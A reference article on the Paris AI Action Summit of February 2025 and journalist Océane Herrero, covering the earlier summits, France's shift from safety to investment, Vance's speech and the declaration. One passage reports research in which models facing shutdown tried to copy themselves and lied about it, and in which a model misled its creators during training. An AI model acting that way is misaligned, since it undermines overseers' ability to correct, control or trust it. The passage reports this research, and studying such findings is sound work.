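# Océane Herrero and the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

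## Who Océane Herrero is and what the Paris summit followed

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it. It followed summits in Britain in November 2023 and South Korea in May 2024, which dealt mainly with AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, prepared the Paris meeting, which had a much wider agenda. It ended with a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

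Océane Herrero covers AI in Paris for Politico, a news organisation that specialises in politics and policy, so the summit fell within her beat. Her articles about it were not available for this reference, so their wording, sourcing and judgement cannot be assessed here. Other sources document her career, her sworn testimony to the French parliament on a related subject, and her contribution to one later article about the international effort to make AI safe.

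### Herrero's career and testimony

Most of this outline of Herrero's career comes from speaker biographies on the website of Les Rencontres Économiques, an annual French economics forum. She graduated in journalism from ESJ Lille and also studied in Toulouse and Nottingham. She started at the regional newspaper *Sud Ouest* in La Rochelle, served an apprenticeship at the daily *L'Opinion*, and freelanced for *L'Express*, *Slate* and *Le Monde*'s magazine *M*, among others. At *Le Figaro* she reported on business and economics, with a particular interest in technology. By 2023 she was at Politico, working on the newsletter *Paris Influence*. According to her 2025 forum biography, she has covered artificial intelligence, platform regulation and start-ups since 2023. The forum listed her for a session on AI in July 2024, seven months before the summit. None of this material includes her own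 view of AI risk.

Éditions du Rocher published her book, *Le Système TikTok*, in April 2023. Its subtitle translates as "how the Chinese platform shapes our lives". Because of the book, she appeared on 23 April 2025 before the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025), a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. The hearing is the fullest record of her own words, but the summit, held ten weeks earlier, did not come up.

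Herrero told the deputies under oath that she had no ties to the companies under discussion and that only her employer paid her, for her journalism. She had begun writing the book in 2022, when people who followed social media from a distance found the subject slightly frivolous. She drew on conversations with users, psychologists, influencers and people responsible for the platform, and on her own time on TikTok. She also interviewed several moderators for the French market. One of them had to watch more than ten live videos at once, and another checked about a hundred recorded videos an hour for cigarettes and alcohol. Herrero said that while she was writing the book, TikTok answered her repeated requests only in writing and rather formulaically, but that it had since become easier for journalists to deal with.

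Herrero acknowledged the limits of her knowledge. When a deputy asked what heavy use would do to children's brains by adulthood, she replied that she was not a psychologist and pointed him to an internal TikTok study from 2019, which had become public through American litigation. The study estimated that a user forms a habit after 260 videos, and it linked compulsive use to higher anxiety and weaker memory and analytical skills. She also declined to estimate what TikTok now paid creators, because she had not spoken to any about it recently.

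Herrero came closest to a policy position when discussing whether regulating TikTok was futile. Laure Miller, the inquiry's rapporteur, suggested that a company with no interest in changing its algorithm might need more radical treatment. Herrero answered that platforms have something to lose. When X, formerly Twitter, loosened its moderation rules, European investigations followed and some advertisers left, and TikTok also depends heavily on advertising. She added that TikTok's moderation was still not good, since content promoting eating disorders was easy to find on the app. Before considering tougher measures, she wanted to know the reason for them. She said a forced sale would remove the link with China, which was the Americans' concern, but asked why measures to protect minors should apply only to TikTok when so many rivals have copied its endless vertical feed.

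AI came up only briefly. On a trip to China the previous year, Herrero had seen a girl of about six using Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, without her mother watching. The girl was looking at a partly AI-generated video about the most violent deaths in history.

### Her name on coverage of AI safety

Journa, a public byline index, credits Herrero as co-writer of one article on the summits, Politico's *How the global effort to keep AI safe went off the rails* (Haeck, Bristow and Herrero, 2026). It lists the article under 17 February 2026, about a year after Paris and in the month India hosted the next summit in the series. The headline is plainly a verdict on the summits' original purpose. But editors often write headlines, and a three-name byline does not show who reported or argued what, so this is weak evidence of what Herrero herself thinks.

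Other Politico coverage of the summit was by her colleagues. The Week's *The AI arms race*, a digest of press comment from the week after the summit, summarises a Politico article on how fear of human extinction had given way to talk of growth, and credits it to Pieter Haeck alone. Tom Bristow had the byline on Politico's report that Britain and the United States had snubbed the final statement. Politico evidently divided its summit coverage among several reporters, so an article it published that week is not necessarily Herrero's work.

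### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Haeck's comparison began with the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the idea of such a meeting to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted the summit to discuss the ethical use of AI. It had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

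Five years later, priorities had changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, which, according to Ritchie and colleagues, heightened worries that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough. That approach left existing regulators to police the uses of AI and avoided regulating the technology itself. The government responded by setting up an institute to monitor the risks and by calling the summit. But it had not yet legislated on the development of the most advanced models when it asked other countries to take the danger seriously.

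The meeting concentrated on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, it emphasized two dangers, misuse and loss of control, with strong American support. Misuse means using a capable system to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious code. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In its account of the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that a well-regarded private-sector delegate said systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might behave in ways that humans would find difficult to control.

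On the first day the governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) counts 28 signatories and says they accepted that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity and that they should cooperate on safety research and regulation. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries at the meeting, and other tallies reach 29. The counts probably differ because some include the host and the European Union and others don't.

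The Declaration was notable mainly for who signed it. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Brazil, India and Indonesia also signed, and the Carnegie Endowment judged the summit's progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". That praise rests partly on a generous reading. Carnegie described these countries as joining a commitment to test models before deployment, but the Declaration stated a shared concern and an agreement to work together, without obliging anyone to test or hold back a model.

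Britain and the United States, the two closest allies at the summit, also showed signs of rivalry. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave her own speech in London about regulating both existing AI models and more advanced future ones. Ministers from both countries had to deny a split over who should lead. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* noted at the time that governments had not agreed on what global AI rules might look like, or even who should draft them.

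Bletchley's more lasting results were institutions. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to study and test advanced models, and Carnegie described the pair as the first in a planned global network. The summit also prompted governments to commission a scientific review of the risks from general-purpose AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed an interim version and appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

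More than 90 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which was meant to give governments with very different interests a common account of the evidence. The report left open how dangerous AI is, and its foreword acknowledges that experts still disagree about the direction of frontier AI and the scope of its effects. It was still useful to diplomats because a delegation could accept it as a reference without accepting anyone's forecast.

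### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main addition was to involve AI companies, and the news outlet Semafor reported that sixteen of the world's leading AI firms made new commitments there to develop their systems safely. The companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, stating in advance which dangerous abilities they would look for in their models and what they would do if they found them. No regulator would enforce these promises, but publication would at least give outsiders something to hold a company to. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, records that the companies had undertaken to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit.

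Far fewer people attended the government side of the Seoul summit than had attended Bletchley, and Semafor took this as a sign that interest in safety was fading. Attendance is a weak measure of interest, since follow-up meetings rarely draw as many people as the first. The lists of signatories are better evidence. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries, with an EU representative, adopted a second statement. China adopted neither, although observers at Bletchley, less than seven months earlier, had been most impressed that China and the United States signed the same document.

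The language of the summits was also changing, with safety now one goal among several. The Seoul Declaration was about "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, and the ministers' statement used the same three aims. France signed both. When the French hosts later emphasized innovation and inclusion at their own summit, they were using language that the safety summits had already adopted.

The Seoul summit also extended the network of AI safety institutes. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said his country planned to open its own institute in 2024 and join the network.

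### What Paris was due to take up

The French hosts therefore inherited unfinished work. Sixteen companies were due to publish their safety frameworks. Bengio's panel was about to deliver a report that governments had commissioned and would have to respond to, and the organisers had scheduled it for discussion under the heading "Trust in AI". The new institutes needed political backing, and after Seoul the hosts had to bring China back into the talks while keeping the United States involved.

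According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Paris was meant to continue building a global consensus on the safety and security of frontier AI. RUSI wrote this after the event, in disappointment, and it reflects how people concerned with safety understood the series. The French government did not have to share that understanding, because neither declaration bound a later host to an agenda. Britain, which had started the series, had set its direction mainly by persuasion and could do little to enforce it. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight.

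There were early signs that France would do so. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Carnegie Endowment warned that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control in favour of its own vision of global AI governance.

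## How France moved the summit from safety to action

Anne Bouverot had already worked on France's place in AI before Macron asked her to prepare the summit. She took a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure in the early 1990s, decided that the technology would not affect society any time soon, and went into telecommunications. According to *Anne Bouverot*, a Tokyo Forum speaker profile, she spent more than 20 years at the operator Orange, then ran the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and the digital security company Morpho. In early 2024 she was finishing a report as co-chair of the government's AI commission when one of Macron's aides called to offer her the unpaid post of special envoy. The French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025) dates her appointment to March 2024, the month she delivered the report to Macron.

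The report already contained much of the argument for changing the summit. In the Carnegie analysis *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) accused France of deprioritizing misuse and loss of control, and described the commission's reasoning. The commission largely treated the extreme risks of advanced AI as hype, and suspected that talk of them helped justify rules that would keep newcomers out of a market American companies already led. One example was an American executive order requiring providers of computing power to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commissioners read it as an attempt to slow foreign rivals, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget points out that Washington imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies too.

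The suspicion about motives is separate from the judgement about risk, because a rule can favour established companies and still address a real danger. Pouget warned that France would have to do more than deny the danger, because public and expert opinion both leaned towards caution. The EU's AI Act, which binds France, was also due to regulate misuse and loss of control.

France had its own commercial interests. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, writes that France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the AI Act during negotiations, arguing that it could be lethal for companies such as Mistral AI, the leading French developer. France voted for the Act only after securing amendments.

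### Why the name changed

The summit had two names in the summer of 2024. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024), an order seconding a budget adviser to the organisers, still called it the summit on the *sécurité*, or safety, of artificial intelligence. The next day, in Washington, Bouverot called it the AI Action Summit on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024).

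The host, Tammy Haddad, asked Bouverot why. She replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She added that after two summits the organisers had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". Only the first is a reason to drop safety as the subject, because a safety summit could also have produced concrete results.

Bouverot's main goal was "public interest AI", by which she meant helping countries in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe get computing power, data and practical training. She doubted that frontier models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) meant much to citizens around the world. She preferred to discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

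Bouverot wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, only a review of the existing ones. When Haddad objected that "voluntary" basically meant no one was checking, she agreed that people had to either trust the companies or not know. She proposed technical standards, with each company publishing how well it met them. She also thought test results should be public, except those concerning national security. In principle, this is more demanding than the Seoul commitments, but it depends on someone first agreeing on the standards.

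They recorded the interview on the day of the CrowdStrike outage, which disrupted Microsoft systems and grounded flights. Bouverot observed that chatbots were not critical systems, since losing access to one is annoying but doesn't delay flights. She concluded that the authorities should look at particular uses, such as AI in aviation, and apply procedures like those the industries already have. This makes sense for systems that fail while people depend on them, but it is weaker against misuse and loss of control, where the danger comes from what a general-purpose model can do, whichever industry it was sold to.

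By December, Bouverot's explanation of the name had become more balanced. In White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview “Global Ecosystem of AI Coming Together”* (2024), she said that "action" meant mitigating AI's risks and pursuing its opportunities.

### The five themes

From the summer of 2024, more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society worked in five groups, each led by its own envoy. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives the groups' aims.

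| Theme | Envoy | What the organisers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and tools |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories tracking AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, with respect for copyright and reliable news |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Shared technical solutions and common standards for safety and security |
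| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A framework to coordinate the many existing initiatives |

The organisers' best evidence for a wider meeting was that seven countries belonged to all the main international AI policy initiatives, while 119 belonged to none. A government outside those initiatives, with no AI developer of its own, had more reason to ask about access to the technology than about testing frontier models.

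Safety came under "Trust in AI". The organisers described safety and security as central to trust, and trust as a precondition for their overarching aim, public interest AI. Poupard's group had more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. Its broad remit included cybersecurity, manipulated information, ethics and discrimination, as well as a review of the companies' existing safety commitments. It still included serious harm from malicious use, one of the two dangers emphasized at Bletchley, but not the other, loss of control.

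ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, contributed to this theme and reported in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that it had presented several months of work with French and foreign partners. Neuillé also notes that France announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute, a week before the summit. So the French state was still building some capacity to evaluate AI models while it moved safety away from the centre of the summit. But the sessions ran in parallel, and a minister or chief executive could spend the day at the Grand Palais without attending one on safety.

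### Bouverot and Russell on loss of control

Shortly before the summit, an interviewer asked Bouverot why the agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said. In her view, Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment". She thought the world's attention had since moved to tangible effects. She said France had not caused that change, but she was happy with it.

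Some researchers had wanted such a change for reasons unrelated to French industry. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns. She also thought much of the talk about it gave policymakers nothing they could do now.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, objected in the same article. He said that people concerned about safety believed the French had downgraded the issue. The change looked to him like a way of announcing that France wanted to "charge ahead" and would put no obligations on companies that came to do business there.

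Russell also disputed the claim about evidence. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research placed leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The same month Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its creators during training. Russell said people had been writing about exactly these things for ten years.

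Neither experiment showed a system escaping human control. The researchers had built the situations, and the attempts at copying failed. If Bouverot meant that no AI had yet escaped human control, she was right. But she said there was no evidence of the *risk*, and models that try to avoid shutdown and then lie about it are evidence of a risk, even if nobody can say how large it is. She also said she wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, said expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varied widely. Unlike Bouverot, he thought governments should respond to that uncertainty by taking precautions before scientists agreed, because the harm could be so severe.

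### The economic aim

On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, Bouverot described its aims to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She said its purpose was vast and hard to reduce to one point, but that it included the clear economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. She described a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, built on smaller open-source models for specific uses. She also said that the more people understood and tried AI, the more they would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction.

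The deputies asked about jobs, energy, discrimination, child protection and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap model had just shaken the markets. Nobody asked about losing control of AI. Existential risk came up only when Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, described opinion as split between "techno-optimists" and "alarmists".

On television the evening before the summit began, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the next few years. Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* reports that he compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, and called it "the same ratio". That is roughly true by population, as the United States has about five times as many people as France.

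In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a speech at the Grand Palais, Macron (2025) said that the €109 billion consisted of private investment, foreign and French. The Reuters reporter Gabriel Stargardter listed some of the pledges. The United Arab Emirates would provide possibly as much as €50 billion in financing, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned €20 billion, together almost two-thirds of the total. Fluidstack, a cloud company, had signed a memorandum with the government for a supercomputer, with €10 billion in the first phase. Some of the money had been pledged earlier, such as Amazon's in May 2024.

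These were plans, and some have since grown. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*, from June 2026, reports that Brookfield now intended to invest €30 billion. It also reports that the Abu Dhabi company MGX and the French public investment bank Bpifrance expected to choose a second AI site soon, at a cost of about €7.5 billion. Neither item shows how much anyone had spent.

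The French state's own spending was far smaller, at about €2.5 billion since 2018 according to the organisers. The public audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), estimated spending on the first phase of the national AI strategy at €1.3 billion and found that the state had tracked the money poorly. In a 2026 question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy cited the €109 billion alongside another €655 million of public funds announced that June. The deputy also cited the court's finding that nobody had steered the national strategy for eight months after its coordinator left in July 2025.

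The European figure combined private and public money. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "mobilise" €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and that the Commission's initiative added €50 billion. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, so not all of the public money was new.

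Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI that Bouverot had been promoting since the previous summer, was meant to pay for open datasets and tools that countries without large AI companies could use. Before the summit, the organisers were aiming for €2.5 billion over five years, with half from governments and the rest split between industry and philanthropy. Five weeks after the summit, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, called the event an immense success and said that Current AI was starting with €400 million from public and private backers, about a sixth of the target (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). Current AI was the project closest to Bouverot's stated main goal, and it started with less than half a percent of the sum that Macron announced for investment in France.

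The imbalance matched what people at the summit described. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, OpenAI executives said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety. OpenAI had an interest in giving that account, but Macron's speech supports it. He used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" and offered investors 35 sites and plentiful nuclear electricity.

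### Simpler rules

Macron also promised that France would move faster by following what he called the Notre-Dame approach, after the rebuilding of the Paris cathedral: fix a deadline, streamline procedures and put somebody in charge. He wanted to use it for data centres and market authorisations for AI. He then extended the promise to Europe, which he said had to "simplify our regulations" and "synchronize with the rest of the world". But in the same speech he promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children, and he left "smart regulation" for the leaders to discuss the next day.

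Von der Leyen told those leaders that the EU had to cut red tape, without giving details. The first specific step came within hours. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reports that the Commission announced in Brussels that it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, and that legislators who wanted to keep debating it would have to make the case for it. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation in court, partly by easing the burden of proof. It had never become law, so nobody lost an existing right. The AI Act, whose first provisions had taken effect on 2 February, stayed in force.

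Hersey sees the decision as part of a European retreat under heavy pressure. The timing fits, although the Commission could hardly have made the decision in the few hours after von der Leyen's speech. The summit also did not clearly show that regulation was deterring investment. OpenAI said that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it overhauled its rules, yet investors had just promised France €109 billion with the AI Act already law. Benoît Tabaka of Google France had given the deputies a more mixed account on 5 February. He named two obstacles to building data centres in France: land and electricity were not always available in the same place, and European rules, including those on AI, were still unsettled.

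Chappaz told the same committee in March that she would make sure France applied the AI Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation. She described it as a law that governs the uses of AI and not the technology itself, as France had argued it should during the negotiations. But the final Act also puts duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. France had tried to weaken these rules.

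## Vance's speech and the declaration the US and UK did not sign

The United States had strongly supported Bletchley's emphasis on misuse and loss of control. By February 2025 it had a new government under Donald Trump. His vice-president, JD Vance, came to Paris on his first trip abroad in office. He spoke for about fifteen minutes at the Grand Palais on the morning of 11 February, directly after Modi. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) is a full transcript.

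### What Vance said

Vance told the leaders that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he dismissed as "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that conferences on new technology tended to be too risk-averse, and that AI called for the opposite. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that the administration would make sure workers gained from AI.

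Vance attributed America's lead to its light regulation, which he said had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. He said other countries were welcome to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". But he cited reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American companies, and said "America cannot and will not accept that".

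Vance gave two European laws as examples. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also said the GDPR, a privacy law, imposed such high legal costs that some smaller firms blocked European users. Neither law is mainly about AI, and Vance did not name the AI Act, which is. Even if he was right about the cost of both laws, that would not show that testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities costs too much.

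Vance also argued that strict rules protect the companies that are already ahead. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those with "an incumbent advantage", and that governments should ask who benefits when a huge company asks for safety rules. France's AI commission had raised much the same suspicion about American companies a year earlier. His argument was in tension with his defence of American business abroad, because the largest American technology companies are incumbents too. He promised "big tech" and "little tech" a level playing field, but did not explain how a government could tell a self-serving safety rule from a necessary one.

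In the speech's best-known line, from a passage on energy, Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won with reliable power plants and chip factories. Near the end, he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

Vance did take one danger seriously, the misuse of AI by authoritarian regimes. He said they had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his administration would keep American AI and chips out of their hands. His answer to misuse was to deny adversaries the technology, whereas the earlier summits had turned to testing models. He never mentioned loss of control. He closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and compared AI to such weapons, which are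 dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out Bengio and Russell's worry that an AI system, unlike a sword, might act against the person using it.

Vance's warning about foreign partners clearly referred to China, though he did not name it. He spoke of cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with the regimes that export them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprint of a Guardian report.

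Vance promised workers higher wages, better benefits, training and "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He gave no evidence for this prediction. The French organisers had treated AI's effect on jobs as an open question.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring commentary from an American think tank, presented the speech as a turning point and a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. The speech was certainly a rebuke to Brussels, but on safety Vance was following his hosts, who had dropped "safety" from the summit's name seven months earlier. He said he liked the "deregulatory flavor" of the conversations in Paris, and CSIS thought he clearly agreed with Macron's decision to play down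 risks and rights.

Vance left after his speech, so he missed von der Leyen, who spoke next, and Macron's closing address. Macron, like the Commission, wanted less red tape, but he also argued that people would reject AI as unreliable unless regulation gave them reason to trust it.

### The text of the Paris statement

That day the French presidency published the summit's declaration, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories to this Paris statement affirmed six priorities:

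- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without concentrating the market in a few companies
- good effects on work and growth
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

The declaration contained few concrete measures. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, had founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for the job-market observatories that the French organisers had wanted.

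Safety appears several times in the declaration, but with little detail. "Safe" is one of the adjectives in the second priority, and safety is one of the subjects for a "global reflection", in a list that also includes sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In a later, more direct paragraph, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "noted" the voluntary commitments made at them. They also undertook to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of news and public information, and to continue work on transparency.

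That is the only use of the word "risks" in the text. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns on that risk, welcomed the reference in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, but found no commitment to concrete measures.

The statement left out unfinished work that France had inherited from the earlier summits. The signatories did not mention loss of control, the misuse of advanced models to cause serious harm, or the AI safety institutes. They also passed over the *International AI Safety Report* and looked ahead to a scientific panel at the United Nations. They did not ask whether the sixteen companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, nevertheless describes the statement as building on the two earlier declarations.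 The statement praises the earlier summits but adds no new undertaking on the dangers they had emphasised.

Signing the Paris statement created no legal duty. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice to member states, classes it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. All the delegations approved it on the evening of 6 February. Only Italy added a reservation, leaving open whether it would join the public interest platform because too few details were available. American diplomats may have made requests beforehand, but European governments had approved a text five days before Vance's speech, so the speech does not explain why the text gave safety so small a place.

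### How many signed

Press reports gave the number of signatories as 58, 60, 61 or 64. Much of the confusion comes from the Élysée's first list, which has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57 countries. The next six are intergovernmental bodies, including the UN and the OECD, and the last nine are other organisations, such as Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

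The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a cleaner list that includes Cambodia, counts Estonia once, and names only two bodies that are not countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list in English.

| Published figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
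| 58 | Countries on the cleaner list |
| 60 | Those 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 61 | Countries only, after three later additions |
| 64 | Uncertain: either countries and intergovernmental bodies on the first list, or a further addition |

The Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, and apparently some did. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), published on 12 February, attributed the figure of 61 to the French presidency. A day later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) also counted 61 countries, and added the EU and the African Union Commission to reach 63. Neither article names the additional signatories. CSIS gave 61 as the total number of "countries and regional blocs", which matches neither count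 and is probably the same figure loosely described.

The figure of 64 is harder to trace. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article in a trade publication for personnel managers, gave both 60 and 64 without a breakdown. The number may come from the Élysée's original list, where the first 64 entries are the countries and intergovernmental bodies, with Estonia counted twice. It could also be Climate Action's 63 plus one more late signature.

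China is on every version of the list of signatories. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts, so France and India had brought it back just as the United States dropped out. China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, names China in its first sentence and repeats the pledge to make AI "human rights-based". But China conceded less in Paris than at Bletchley, where it had accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The Paris statement supports open models, help for developing countries and a larger role for the UN, and requires nothing of governments that build advanced AI. China's signature suggests that it wanted to stay in the talks, but is little evidence of its views on safety.

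### Why the United States refused

Stargardter reported that the US government did not explain that day why it had not signed, and according to HRD, it still had not done so when HRD published its article. Vance's speech does not directly explain the decision, since he never mentioned the Paris statement.

Journalists therefore looked for reasons in what Vance had said about other things. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Hallam (2025) explained the US refusal by citing Vance's remarks on excessive regulation, ideological bias and the cost of European law. Regulation is the least convincing motive of these, because the statement contains no rules, is not binding, and commits its signatories to making innovation thrive, which Vance also wanted.

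CSIS offered a different explanation, that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This fits the declaration's text better, although CSIS did not say who had reported it. Vance might also have found it hard to accept the promise to protect information integrity, because he had just ridiculed the policing of misinformation, and to sign alongside China, because he had warned against partnership with authoritarian states. All of this is inference, and some of it may be wrong.

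### Why the United Kingdom refused

Early on 11 February, a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The government later objected, in remarks quoted by HRD, that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to deal with the more difficult problems that AI creates for national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text.

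Both objections describe the text accurately. The signatories promised dialogue on governance, a UN panel and less duplication, without saying which body should do what. They did not mention national security. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but that hardly resolves the British complaint, because a criminal or a hostile state could use a civilian model to attack a country's computer networks.

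The objections do not explain why Britain would not sign a vague, non-binding text that it mostly agreed with. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its close intelligence partners, all signed. So did every member of the G7 group of rich democracies except Britain and the United States. Reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington. Starmer's spokesperson replied that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) includes a more direct denial: "This is not about the U.S."

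Britain's other decisions at the summit give the denial some support. It backed a statement on cybersecurity, in line with its stated concern. It also joined the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, led by France and two UN agencies and supported by ten countries. If CSIS was right that the Americans disliked environmental language, a government trying to copy them in everything would probably have stayed out. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so its concern with security was more than an excuse for not signing. Still, the public evidence does not rule out that Britain both had a real objection to the text and was glad not to stand apart from Washington.

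In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity, said that by refusing to sign, the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. He was mainly worried about AI-generated misinformation, the only risk the signatories had named. But some advocates of AI safety welcomed the refusals because they thought the text was too weak to sign.

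## How the safety community and its critics judged the summit

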